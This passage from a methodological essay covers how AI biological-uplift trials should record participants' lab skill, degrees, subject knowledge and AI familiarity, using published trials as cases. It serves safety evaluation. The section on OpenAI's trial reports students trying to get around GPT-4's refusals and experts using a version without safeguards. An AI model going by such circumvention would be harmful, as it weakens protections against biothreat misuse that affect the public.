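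The two-week limit is ambiguous. Two weeks could mean 80 hours of full-time work or two afternoon classes, and the limit could apply to each technique or to all three combined. If it means 80 hours, one participant could have started with about half as much practice as the 156-hour trial provided, while another had none.

Hong and colleagues report that 84% of participants had "novice-level" experience, defined as a total score of 0 to 10. The other 16%, about 24 people, had also met the entry rule. Five participants have no baseline data and may be among them, which would leave about 19 who scored 11 or more. Since pipetting can contribute at most 6 points, each of these participants would have needed at least 5 points from other techniques, more than twice the average.

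People with the same total can have experience in different techniques. Someone with 6 points in pipetting and 5 in qPCR has a total of 11, and so does someone with 6 in pipetting and 5 in cell culture, but only the first is a beginner at the cell culture task. If AI helps beginners and practised people differently, grouping these two together will make that difference harder to detect.

The total score is a reasonable summary of general exposure to laboratory work, and it is good enough for checking that the two arms started out alike. People with experience of one technique tended to have experience of others too. Based on the published spreads, the total would have a standard deviation of about 3 if the five scores were unrelated. The actual figures were 4.7 and 4.6, which correspond to an average correlation of roughly 0.45 between the scores.

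A total score across techniques is much less useful for explaining who succeeded. It lets strength in one technique make up for a complete lack of another, but skill with a pipette won't rescue a contaminated culture. When participants must complete every task in a sequence, their lowest score among the required techniques may be more informative than their total.

Technique scores would also show readers what the trial could test. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit of AI in cell culture. But cell culture scores were so close to zero that the trial had very few people who could have shown such an effect. Active Site helpfully published the average of each technique score in each arm. Trials should also publish, for every level of each score, how many people in each arm attempted the matching task and how many succeeded. An analyst whose attacker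 profile includes practical training in cell culture could then at least see how few such people took part.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller trial recorded laboratory experience only as a label. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. They had to put a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein, which takes about three days.

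On the first attempt, three people in the AI arm and one in the internet-only arm finished all three days. After a second attempt, the counts rose to four and three. A laboratory test did not detect the protein in one finisher's sample from each arm, leaving three confirmed successes in the AI arm and two in the internet-only arm. An expert helped participants who got stuck, so these success rates don't apply to people working alone. Each arm had five people, so one participant changes its success rate by 20 percentage points. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the results as consistent with uplift but too few to establish it.

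The paper describes the participants in one place as having no prior wet-lab experience and in another as having no biology-lab experience. A chemist who has handled liquids for twenty years fits the second description but not the first. Los Alamos employs physicists and engineers as well as office staff, and some of them would have years of practice at careful measurement, even if the task were new to them. The paper has no table of participants' education, age or previous laboratory work, so readers cannot check whether the more practised people ended up in the AI arm. In a group of ten, that could easily happen by chance.

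Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future studies record individual-level demographics as fully as ethics review allows. They also argue for recruiting varied participants, because researchers need to learn how different people use AI. Privacy may limit what a study of ten employees at a named institution can publish about each of them, but even broad bands for hours of laboratory work and level of supervision would have distinguished the chemist from the accountant.

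### Experienced people at the bench

Both of these trials recruited novices. As of late 2026, no published trial appears to have compared experienced people who had AI for bench work with similar people who lacked it. Existing trials of trained biologists used written or computer-based tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists PhD students among the groups its method could cover in future.

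Part of the reason is practical. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and had a researcher on the Active Site trial, points out that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices. Success is also harder to define when the work is new research with no established protocol. METR argues that researchers should start piloting trials of expert uplift now, since the methods will take several rounds to get right.

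There are studies of trained people using AI for tasks other than laboratory work. For example, *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) observed ten researchers who study where molecules sit within tissues as they used an AI system to analyse their own data, but it had no comparison group.

The ten were seven doctoral researchers, two postdoctoral researchers and a clinical pathologist. Job titles like these are a poor measure of bench skill, because one doctoral researcher may have spent four years growing cells while another spent them writing code.

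A trial of experienced people should therefore use the same form as a trial of novices, which would also let analysts compare the results of the two. But the form's top band, "more than 2,000 hours", is too broad for experienced people, because it covers both a second-year doctoral student and a technician with two decades of practice. Splitting that band at 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, would separate them.

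### Testing skill directly

Every answer on a form depends on memory and honesty, and an entry rule like Active Site's gives applicants a reason to understate their experience. A work-sample test avoids part of this problem by having people do a short laboratory task and measuring the result.

The Active Site trial included an exercise that could serve as a model. Participants used pipettes to prepare 15 dilutions of a yellow dye, and a machine measured how much light each sample absorbed, which shows how much dye it contains. Hong and colleagues scored accuracy (how far the samples were from the correct value) and precision (how much repeated samples differed). To succeed, a participant had to keep both figures within 5% for every dilution.

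The two scores detect different faults. Suppose that three samples should each read 1.00 but read 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97. Their average is 0.94, an error of 6%, which misses the standard. Their standard deviation is 0.03, about 3% of the average, which meets it. The person who prepared them works consistently but repeats the same mistake, perhaps misreading the volume setting. A questionnaire would not distinguish this person from someone with unsteady technique, whose samples average exactly 1.00 but scatter widely.

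The exercise could not serve as a baseline measure in that trial because participants did it after randomization, when AI may already have helped those in the AI arm. The median participant passed after about two days in the AI arm and three in the internet-only arm, and participants typically needed five attempts with AI and eight without. A team that wants a baseline should run the test before assigning participants to arms, and allow neither AI nor the internet during it.

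It should also record the size of the errors on a single attempt rather than whether the person eventually passes. So few participants passed at first that Active Site added an easier 10% standard on the second day to let people move on to other tasks. Active Site reports that 82% of the AI arm and 78% of the internet-only arm eventually reached the 5% standard with unlimited attempts. Pass/fail results would therefore have put nearly everyone in the bottom group on the first attempt and most people in the top group by the end.

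A bench test would add little to the cost of a long trial. METR estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $80 per scheduled participant-hour. At that rate, an hour of testing for all 153 people would cost about $12,000, under 1% of the budget. The true figure could be lower, because most of the trial's costs were fixed, according to METR. Participants need safety training before the test, but Active Site already provided it before randomization. For a trial that takes place on a computer, however, a bench test would mean renting a laboratory to measure a skill that the task never uses.

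A bigger limitation is that pipetting is easy to learn. If most novices reach a good standard within days, initial differences in skill may hardly matter by the end of an eight-week trial, though they could matter a lot in a trial that lasts an afternoon. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that many of the failures in the cloning task came before the hands-on stage, and a pipetting test would not have predicted those.

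For longer trials, it would be better to test a skill that takes months to acquire, such as recognising a failing experiment. Having participants grow cells as a test is impractical, since the median participant took 31 days to complete the cell culture task with AI and 45 days without. Showing people 20 photographs of cell cultures and asking which ones are healthy would take about ten minutes, and would come closer to measuring the ability to catch errors that experience is supposed to provide. This test would need a pilot with beginners and experienced people to check that it distinguishes between them.

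Trials can also use existing qualifications as an outside check. The Biotechnician Assistant Credentialing Exam is a computer-based test run by Biotility, a training centre at the University of Florida. Biotility's *Candidate Information Bulletin* (2025) recommends that candidates have at least two years of hands-on experience in a biotechnology programme before taking it. The exam's categories include standard equipment, applied mathematics and experimental design. A pass is easy to verify, but few volunteers will hold the credential, and a computer-based exam can't measure manual skill.

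Another drawback of work-sample scores is that no attacker profile will include measurements such as pipetting error. Their main use for outside analysts is to show how well the answers on the form indicate skill. If a trial publishes the average work-sample score at each level of the form, an analyst who knows only that a modelled attacker spent a year in a laboratory can estimate how skilled such a person usually is. If people at the "guided" and "independent" levels score the same, the analyst will know not to put much weight on that distinction.

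### The counterpart for cyber trials

Trials of AI help with hacking need a similar record. Researchers can ask about years of work in programming and security instead of bench hours, and about the roles the person held, since a job in technical support is poor preparation for finding flaws in software. They can replace the list of laboratory techniques with the kinds of task in the trial, and ask how many of each the person has completed, how recently, and whether they worked alone or in a team. The answers are easier to check than in laboratory trials because many security enthusiasts compete in "capture the flag" contests, where players solve hacking puzzles and the organisers publish the results, so researchers can ask for a contest username and look up the record. However, recent results may partly reflect AI help, which makes them weaker evidence of a person's own skill than contest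 results used to be. A short supervised challenge without AI, before randomization, would serve the same purpose as the pipetting test in a laboratory trial.

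## Recording degrees and subject knowledge

A participant's degree is easy to record, and attacker profiles often include one, but it is harder to determine what knowledge it represents. A biology graduate knows facts that a beginner has to look up, and also knows the technical vocabulary. Vocabulary probably matters more in the internet-only arm, because search engines work best with exact terms, while a chatbot can usually interpret a clumsy description. If so, vocabulary reduces the uplift for graduates because it helps them do better without AI.

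Participants get more help from a model if they can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack both skills, which might explain why models that do well on biology benchmarks helped participants so little in the Active Site trial.

But knowledge can also lead people to reject good advice, which the error-catching model doesn't account for. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models alone scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Someone who half remembers two biology courses might reject a correct answer that a complete beginner would copy down.

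A degree is a crude record of subject knowledge because it leaves out what people taught themselves or learned in a job, and how much they have forgotten since. Degrees also bring advantages that a trial may deliberately remove. For example, a graduate can usually email a former classmate for help, but Active Site blocked email and messaging in both arms, so its trial couldn't measure any benefit from such contacts.

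### Level, field, specialism and year

"Biology graduate" merges several facts that a team should record separately:

| Item | Question | What staff record |
|---|---|---|
| Completed level | What is the highest qualification you have finished? | Level code |
| Current study | What are you studying for now, and which year are you in? | Level code and year of study |
| Field | What is the full title of your main degree or course? | Field code |
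| Specialism | What was your final project or thesis about, or which topic have you studied most? | A few words |
| Year | When did you finish, or when do you expect to? | Calendar year |
| Courses | How many university biology courses have you finished, and how many had laboratory classes? | Two numbers |

For the codes, a team can use the International Standard Classification of Education (ISCED), which UNESCO maintains so that countries can compare their education statistics. Its levels run from 0 to 8. The ones that matter for most trials are:

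| Level | Meaning | Example from the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Upper secondary | High school diploma |
| 4 | After secondary school but below higher education | Vocational certificate |
| 5 | Short-cycle higher education | Associate degree |
| 6 | Bachelor's or equivalent | Bachelor's degree |
| 7 | Master's or equivalent | Master's degree, or a medical degree |
| 8 | Doctorate or equivalent | PhD |

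ISCED codes fields separately, and each extra digit narrows the subject. Code 05 covers natural sciences, mathematics and statistics, 051 covers biological and related sciences, and 0511 is biology. Biochemistry is 0512, chemistry 0531, psychology 0313 and computer science 0613.

The examples below are for two invented participants: the third-year biology student who filled in the laboratory form in the previous section, and an accountant who took a chemistry degree two decades ago.

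| Item | Student | Accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Completed level | 3 | 6 |
| Current study | Level 6, third year | None |
| Field | 0511 (biology) | 0531 (chemistry) |
| Specialism | Genetics | Polymers |
| Year | 2028 (expected) | 2004 |
| Biology courses | 7, of which 2 had laboratory classes | 1, with no laboratory classes |

The accountant ranks three steps above the student by completed level alone, although the student almost certainly knows more biology. Completed level is particularly misleading in trials that recruit at universities, because it puts nearly every undergraduate at level 3, from their first week to their last.

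Even the four-digit field code gives a zoologist who counts birds and a microbiologist who grows bacteria the same code, 0511, so the form also records specialism. The year of the degree is a rough guide to how much a participant has forgotten and whether the course covered current methods.

For analysis, the team needs to turn these answers into one variable with a few levels. A workable scheme for subject training is "none" (no university biology), "some" (one to five courses), "substantial" (six or more courses, or a bachelor's or master's degree in field 051) and "doctorate" (level 8 in field 051). The student's training is "substantial" and the accountant's is "some". The cut-offs are arbitrary, so the team should fix them before seeing any results. Two people who don't know which arm a participant is in should code the answers separately and settle their disagreements afterwards.

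### How coding rules changed the Active Site figures

The published figures from the Active Site trial show what happens without a written rule. Hong and colleagues give participants' fields of study in two places, once as percentages in the text and once as counts in a table of baseline characteristics. The two don't match:

| Participants | Text | Baseline table |
|---|---|---|
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 82% (50% biological, 32% other) | 134 people (87.6%) |
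| Humanities, non-STEM or other | 18% | 10 people (6.5%) |
| No field recorded | Not shown | 9 people (5.9%) |

Missing answers can't explain the gap between the text and the table. The text puts 18 per cent of the 153 outside STEM, which is 27 or 28 people, but the table has at most 19, counting all nine missing answers. So eight or nine people must count as STEM in the table but not in the text. The paper doesn't say why, but the difference probably comes from subjects like psychology and nursing, which only some lists of STEM subjects include. The US National Science Foundation, for instance, counts psychology as a science, while ISCED puts it with the social sciences.

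The difference matters to an analyst whose attacker profile includes people with no scientific training. According to the table, the trial had nine non-STEM participants, five in the internet-only arm and four in the AI arm, which is too few to show anything. If the text is right, there were about three times as many, and the trial could provide a little evidence about them.

The figure of 81% undergraduates has a similar problem. It matches the share of participants without a bachelor's degree (124 of 153), which includes 22 whose highest qualification was a high school diploma and seven with an associate degree. If Active Site calculated the figure this way, it may count people who were not at university as undergraduates.

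Field of study is also missing for nine people, while education level is missing for only five. All four of the extra blanks are in the AI arm. A blank could mean that the person skipped the question or never studied a subject after school. Adding "no subject" as an answer option would distinguish the two.

A trial can avoid all of these problems by publishing the number of people in each arm with each field code. Readers who count psychology as a science can then add code 0313 themselves.

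Hong and colleagues published subgroup analyses, but none tested whether education changed the benefit of AI. Such a test would have been weak because only 22 participants had a bachelor's or master's degree, 7 in the internet-only arm and 15 in the AI arm.

### Trials that span education levels

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, covers a wider range of backgrounds. Accuracy rose from about 5% for novices with the internet alone to just over 17% for novices with AI, a gain of 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. The paper's headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers.

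The study reports accuracy by benchmark, not by participants' background, and its ten "non-STEM" participants did different tasks from its 47 programmers. Within the technical group, uplift varied widely by task even though participants had roughly the same background. On one coding task, AI raised the average score by about 61 points, from 17% to 78%. On a long virology exercise, the AI group scored slightly lower than the control group (53% against 58%), possibly because everybody received the key scientific paper at the start.

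The "non-STEM" label is also loose. An appendix lists the ten participants' education, which is more than most trials disclose. Some had degrees in English, film or communications, but the group also included a computer science student, someone who had studied computer networking, a graduate in sociology and kinesiology, and two people with graduate-level training in psychology, one of them specialising in neuroscience. Depending on what counts, anywhere from none to five of the ten had a scientific or technical background. There is no such list for the 47 programmers.

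The study could have given a better answer without collecting more data. Each of the ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and was due to answer roughly 40 questions. The researchers could have published each person's accuracy with and without AI next to their degree. Ten people are too few to establish that a degree changes uplift, but readers could at least have seen whether the computer science student gained more than the film graduate.

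In the same study, experts answered some of the benchmarks without AI. On a test of practical virology, the experts scored 22%, novices with the internet 5% and novices with AI 28%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three benchmarks with expert scores, although the experts had much less time per question. The gap between the experts and the novices without AI suggests that training strongly predicts success. The study didn't measure whether training changes the uplift, because no experts had AI.

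To compare how much AI helps experts and novices, a trial has to randomize AI access within both groups. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) did this with 50 biologists who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4, an early model, as well as the internet. Everyone answered the same five written research questions, and specialists marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used AI.

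| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The experts' gain in accuracy was three and a half times the students', as would be expected if people need skill to benefit from AI. But none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and each arm of each group had only about 25 people.

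More seriously, the two groups used different versions of the model. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary GPT-4, which sometimes refused. By one automated count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. OpenAI noticed students spending a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. The research version also differed in other ways, such as writing longer lists. Some of the experts' larger gain may therefore be due to the model.

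About half of the students used language models every day, but very few of the experts did. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so the company declined to compare the two groups. This was the right decision, but a record of each student's level and number of biology courses would have shown readers how much the group differed from ordinary undergraduates.

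The GPT-4 results are now mainly of historical interest, but trials of newer models could have the same design problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has additional safeguards that block some biology tasks. A developer that gave Mythos to vetted experts and Fable to student volunteers would repeat OpenAI's mistake. If security rules out giving Mythos to students, the team should give Fable to some of the experts, so that at least one version is used in both groups.

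### What Anthropic discloses about its experts

Anthropic has run several trials with trained biologists and describes them in its system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. In the trial from the Claude Mythos Preview card, participants had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a demanding virology task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

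| Group | Participants | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

The internet-only group had six people, and the earlier trial had its own control group of 11. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the internet-only group.

The card describes the participants as "PhD-level biologists" without expertise in biological weapons or defence. It doesn't give their fields, how long ago they trained or how much laboratory work they had done, and "PhD-level" leaves open whether doctoral students qualified. An ecologist and a virologist would both fit the description, although only the virologist has spent years on the subject of the task.

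With groups this small, the missing information could change how readers interpret the results. People using Opus 4.5 made one fewer critical failure on average than people using the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.5 groups had four days in which to use their 16 hours and the later groups only three, which may be the reason. The gap could also be due to chance or to differences in specialism. If virologists make three fewer critical failures than other biologists, a group of ten with four virologists will average 1.2 fewer than a group with none, which is enough to produce the whole gap. A single line in the card listing each group's specialisms would let readers check whether specialism explains the gap.

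Specialism may also affect how well experts can judge the AI. Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to test Mythos Preview separately from the trial, and several concluded that it is most helpful in the areas the user knows least about. One cautioned that they may have this impression partly because errors are harder to notice outside one's own field. An expert's opinion of how much the AI helped is therefore a poor substitute for measuring results in both arms.

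The participants' training may have added little on the virology protocol. Over five runs, the AI working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the biologists using it. A beginner might still have done worse with the same model by misdirecting it, but the result is a good reason to include some beginners next time.

Earlier disclosures gave less detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which lists developers' uplift trials, describes the participants in an Anthropic trial only by the two contractors that supplied them, SepalAI and Mercor. It lists none for six other developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

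This information is more valuable because developers define their risk categories in terms of training. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, Anthropic already assumes that several of its models could significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", so its current assessments focus on whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers. To check either judgement against trial data, an outsider has to decide which participants had a basic technical background and which were experts. Codes for each participant's level, field and specialism would make that possible. The review also urges Anthropic to scale up its evaluations with human participants.

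### Comparing separate expert and novice trials

Since few trials include both experts and novices, it is tempting to take the uplift from an expert trial and subtract the uplift from a novice trial. The result mixes two differences:

**uplift in expert trial − uplift in novice trial = (experts − novices, in the expert trial's conditions) + (novices in the expert trial's conditions − novices in their own)**

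Only the first term on the right is about expertise. The second is how much novices' uplift would change if they had the expert trial's task, model and time limit. Neither trial measures this change, because the expert trial included no novices.

Results can differ widely between trials even when both recruit novices. The Active Site trial and the Scale AI and SecureBio study both gave novices leading models from mid-2025. AI lowered success on the core laboratory tasks by 1.4 percentage points in the Active Site trial and raised success on the computer-based tasks by about 12 points in the other study. If the second study had recruited experts, many readers would have attributed the 13-point gap to expertise.

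Model progress can reverse the conclusion about which group benefits more. Suppose novices gain 5 points from a 2025 model and experts gain 15 points from a 2026 model on the same task. If novices would have gained 20 points from the 2026 model, experts benefit less than novices, even though they appear to benefit more.

Anthropic's trials differ in most of these ways. Participants in the earlier trials had up to two days for a planning exercise, while the biologists in the later trial wrote a laboratory protocol. The models, scoring and recruitment also changed. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* calls the earlier exercises novice trials, but comparing them with the protocol trial would provide almost no evidence on whether a PhD increases uplift.

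The remedy is to put people with different levels of training in the same trial, with the same task, model and time limit, and to randomize AI access within each level. A team that can recruit only one group can still help by reusing the task and scoring rules from an earlier trial with the other group. It should also give some participants the model used in that trial, if it is still available, because otherwise AI progress between the trials will look like an effect of education.

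### A short knowledge test

A test can measure what participants know, however they learned it. It would identify self-taught enthusiasts who entered "none" on the form, and graduates who have forgotten most of their degree. Fifteen questions should give a rough measure and fit easily into the half-hour allowed for the test in the optional set.

The test's difficulty has to suit the participants. Novices scored 5% on the virology test in the Scale AI and SecureBio study even with the internet. That test would be useless as a baseline for them because nearly everyone would score near the bottom. Questions ranging from secondary-school biology to the final year of a degree would work better. With fifteen questions and four options each, somebody who guesses every answer will get between one and seven right about 97% of the time, so the team should sort people into two or three broad bands and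 ignore small differences.

Part of the test should measure the ability to judge advice, since that is a main reason to expect knowledge to change uplift. Participants could read ten short answers of the kind an AI might give, five right and five wrong, and mark the ones they would not trust. One wrong answer might be that, to dilute a solution tenfold, you add 10 ml of it to 100 ml of water. (That dilutes it elevenfold. The correct amount of water is 90 ml.)

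Scoring has to penalise false alarms as well as misses. A simple score is the share of wrong answers a person marks minus the share of right answers they mark. Somebody who marks four of the five wrong answers and one of the five right ones scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Somebody who marks every answer catches all five errors but scores 1 − 1 = 0. The two shares are also worth recording separately, because the second measures the tendency to reject good advice.

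The main danger is that the test gives participants hints about the task. In the Active Site trial, participants received only high-level objectives and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. A question that named the correct reagent would have given away part of the task. The comparison between arms would still have been fair, because both would have seen the question, but it would no longer have measured uplift for people who start without the hint.

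A knowledge test that gives participants hints will usually make AI look less useful, because the AI could have supplied those hints itself. Suppose that, without a test, 10% of the internet-only arm and 30% of the AI arm succeed. If a test question teaches everyone the name of a key technique, success might rise to 20% in the internet-only arm but only to 32% in the AI arm. The measured uplift would then fall from 20 percentage points to 12.

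Teams can reduce the risk by asking about neighbouring topics rather than the task itself, and by never telling participants which answers were right. A cell culture trial could ask about dilutions, the parts of a cell and how bacteria grow. Using ordinary textbook material also avoids teaching anyone something hazardous. Participants may still read up on the questions they got stuck on, so it helps if those questions aren't about the task.

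A pilot without AI can check whether coaching is still a problem. The team gives the test to a randomly chosen half of the participants, then compares how well the two halves do on the first stage of the task. If the tested half does clearly better, the questions need changing. A small pilot will detect only a large effect, but a little coaching would matter much less than not knowing what participants understood at the start.

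## Recording familiarity with AI tools

"AI familiarity" can mean what participants think of AI, how much they have used it, how well they get useful answers from it, or how well they catch its mistakes. Trials should record these four separately, because a daily chatbot user may never have checked an answer, and someone who distrusts chatbots may be very good at spotting their errors.

An extension of the error-catching model shows how each one could affect uplift. As before, a is the chance that the AI's advice on a step is right, c the chance that the user repairs wrong advice, and s the chance of completing the step unaided. Now let a differ between users, since some ask better questions, and suppose that a user consults the AI on only a share v of the steps. The average uplift per step is then:

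**u = v · [a + (1 − a) · c − s]**

Attitude mainly affects v, skill at getting useful answers affects a, and skill at catching wrong ones affects c. Past use doesn't directly affect any term in the formula. It matters only as a proxy for attitude and these two skills, and only if people learn from practice.

A questionnaire about attitudes to AI would rank an enthusiast well above a sceptic, even if the sceptic gained more from using it. For example, two participants might each complete 10% of steps without AI. The enthusiast consults the AI on every step, gets correct advice 40% of the time and never notices an error, so she completes 40% of steps, an uplift of 30 percentage points. The sceptic consults it on only half of the steps, but he gets correct advice 70% of the time and repairs 60% of the errors. He completes 49% of steps, an uplift of 39 points.

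### What each instrument measures

| Instrument | Attitude | Past use | Getting useful answers | Catching wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology acceptance scale | Yes | No | No | No |
| Self-reported experience | No | Yes | Roughly | Very roughly |
| Self-rated competence | Partly | No | Only in the person's own opinion | Only in the person's own opinion |
| Usage logs from the trial | Partly | No | No | No |
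| Transcripts and notebooks from the trial | No | No | Yes, but only in the AI arm | Yes, but only in the AI arm |
| Practical test before the trial | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The Active Site trial used a 12-item technology acceptance scale, a type of questionnaire developed to study why people take up new tools. Six items cover how useful people find language models, and six cover how easy they find them to use. Hong and colleagues report average scores of 3.9 out of 5 in the internet-only arm and 3.8 in the AI arm, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7. So most participants liked AI, and few were real sceptics.

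Even the ease-of-use items are weak measures of skill, because a person who types one-line questions and believes every answer may find AI very easy to use.

Attitudes also change with experience. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet-only arm became more convinced that it would have helped. A team that wants to record attitude as a baseline trait therefore has to measure it before participants start work.

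Active Site also asked participants about their previous experience with language models, and Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that this experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture. But their paper doesn't give the wording of the question or the distribution of answers, so readers can't tell whether an "experienced" participant used AI weekly or hourly, or how many participants had never used it.

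### Experience with which tool?

A METR trial of programmers suggests that questions about past use should name the tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) reports that 16 developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI use randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

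Nearly all of these developers had used language models before, but fewer than half had used Cursor, the AI code editor that most worked with in the trial. The only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor practice worked faster with AI. One person's result can't establish that practice was the reason, but a general question about "AI experience" would have put almost everyone in the same group and hidden the difference in Cursor experience.

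Self-rated competence may also be unreliable, because people who misjudge whether AI has helped them, as the developers did, may misjudge how well they use it. Anand and Idan found that "AI Interaction Competence" predicted who gained from AI, but the students rated their own competence, so the result may partly reflect their confidence.

In an early 2026 update on its follow-up trial, METR reported that some developers had declined to take part, or had held back tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. A laboratory trial that may withhold AI for eight weeks could lose its most practised users for the same reason. If researchers ask applicants about their AI use before explaining the two arms, they can see whether those who then drop out are the heavier users.

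### Why usage during the trial is not a baseline trait

Usage logs look like an attractive alternative to asking participants, because software records use automatically and participants don't have to remember it. In the Active Site trial, the AI arm averaged 23 prompts a day. Total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

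These logs cover the period after participants received the AI, so usage is partly a consequence of the treatment. It depends on how useful the AI was and how much trouble the participant was having. Suppose the AI arm has 40 strong participants, who succeed 80% of the time, and 40 weaker ones, who succeed 40% of the time. Weaker participants get stuck more often, so 30 of them become heavy users, compared with 10 of the strong ones. Even if heavy use doesn't change anyone's chance of success, heavy users will succeed 50% of the time and light users 70%.

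A more basic problem is that participants in the internet-only arm have no record of AI use. To estimate uplift for heavy users, an analyst would have to compare them with the internet-only participants who would have used AI heavily if they had received it, and nobody knows who those participants are. Testing both arms before the trial avoids this problem, because the analyst can compare high scorers who had AI with high scorers who did not.

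Hong and colleagues found that neither tokens per session nor the number of images uploaded predicted success at cell culture within the AI arm. They conclude that this "argues against a simple dose-response relationship" between AI use and results, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each additional standard deviation of token use, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which is consistent with heavy use being harmful or very helpful.

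Token counts are also a crude measure of use, because one long DNA sequence pasted into a chat can outweigh dozens of short questions. The published figure that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image leaves out images sent to Claude, because the data from Claude had no file export. Claude accounted for about a quarter of all tokens, so the true share who never uploaded an image may be lower.

Logs are still worth keeping because a team can use them to check whether people in the AI arm used the AI, and whether answers to the pre-trial questions predicted who would.

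### What a training course does to the sample

Active Site wanted all 153 participants to start from a common baseline, so they took a four-hour course on using language models before randomization. It covered writing prompts, working with images and documents, and guarding against invented answers. The exercises used generic scenarios, some close to biology, but no examples from the trial's tasks.

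A course like this raises the minimum skill level, since the people who know least have the most to learn. It probably also narrows the spread of skill, which makes it harder to tell from the trial whether skill matters. After the course, neither arm includes untrained newcomers, so the sample no longer represents attackers who are untrained newcomers.

Reweighting by what people could do before the course doesn't solve this. In the earlier invented example, uplift was 5 percentage points for newcomers and 20 for practised users. Suppose a course raises uplift to 12 points for newcomers and 21 for practised users. If 80% of attackers are untrained newcomers and the rest are practised users, the correct uplift is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points. Reweighting the results of a trial that included the course gives 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 21 = 13.8 points.

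Whether that is an error depends on what the analyst wants to know. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025. One interviewee complained that people conflate how much AI helps users at their current skill level with how much the same AI will help once users have had a few years to get better at using it. Decisions about releasing a model often depend on future skill, because the model will still be in use when people have improved.

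Another interviewee, who worked at an AI company, expected a complete newcomer to gain little from AI at first, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. These are practitioners' judgements rather than measurements, and the study isn't fully independent of the Active Site trial, since Hong is one of its authors. But a determined attacker could easily practise for six months, which is the best argument for training participants.

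Most of the people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed for the STREAM appendix also thought that participants in a test of an AI's maximum capability should receive training or already know the tools. Without training, people may not realise that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment. Many interviewees had seen participants in AI arms use the AI less than researchers expected, while some had seen participants rely on it so heavily that they neglected the internet.

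One reason not to train participants to use AI is that an outside analyst needs the whole range of users in the trial for reweighting. Another is that training could teach participants about the task itself. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if only the AI arm takes a course, the course could convey subject knowledge and inflate the uplift, and they suggest training both arms. That makes the comparison fair, but any subject knowledge the course conveys could then hide some of the uplift, as a leading question in a knowledge test could.

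A short course may also fail to produce skilled users. Active Site's course covered image tools, yet many participants apparently never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more prompting expertise than participants had, even after the course, and that their trial may underestimate what proficient novices could do. METR lists teaching novices to get the most out of new models as an open problem for future trials. Participants given four hours of training may therefore resemble neither untrained attackers nor those who have practised for months.

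For a developer deciding whether to release a model, training participants to use AI is the better choice, because underestimating what attackers could learn to do is more dangerous than overestimating it. But the team should test participants' AI skill both before and after the course, so that outside analysts can see how skilled each participant was at the start and whether the course helped.

A large trial could also randomize the training, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, by giving the course to half of each arm. This takes many participants. With 153 people, each of the four groups would have about 38. If around 60% of each group succeeded, the 95% margin of error on the difference between uplift with and without the course would be about ±31 percentage points.

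Paskov and colleagues report other ways that practitioners deal with differences in AI skill. Some accept only applicants above a certain level, which makes participants more uniform but means the trial provides no evidence about people below that level. Some randomize separately within each level of experience, which takes almost no extra work and puts both newcomers and practised users in each arm. Others adjust for skill in the analysis, which corrects a chance imbalance between the arms but can't make up for kinds of people missing from the sample.

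### What the Active Site transcripts reveal

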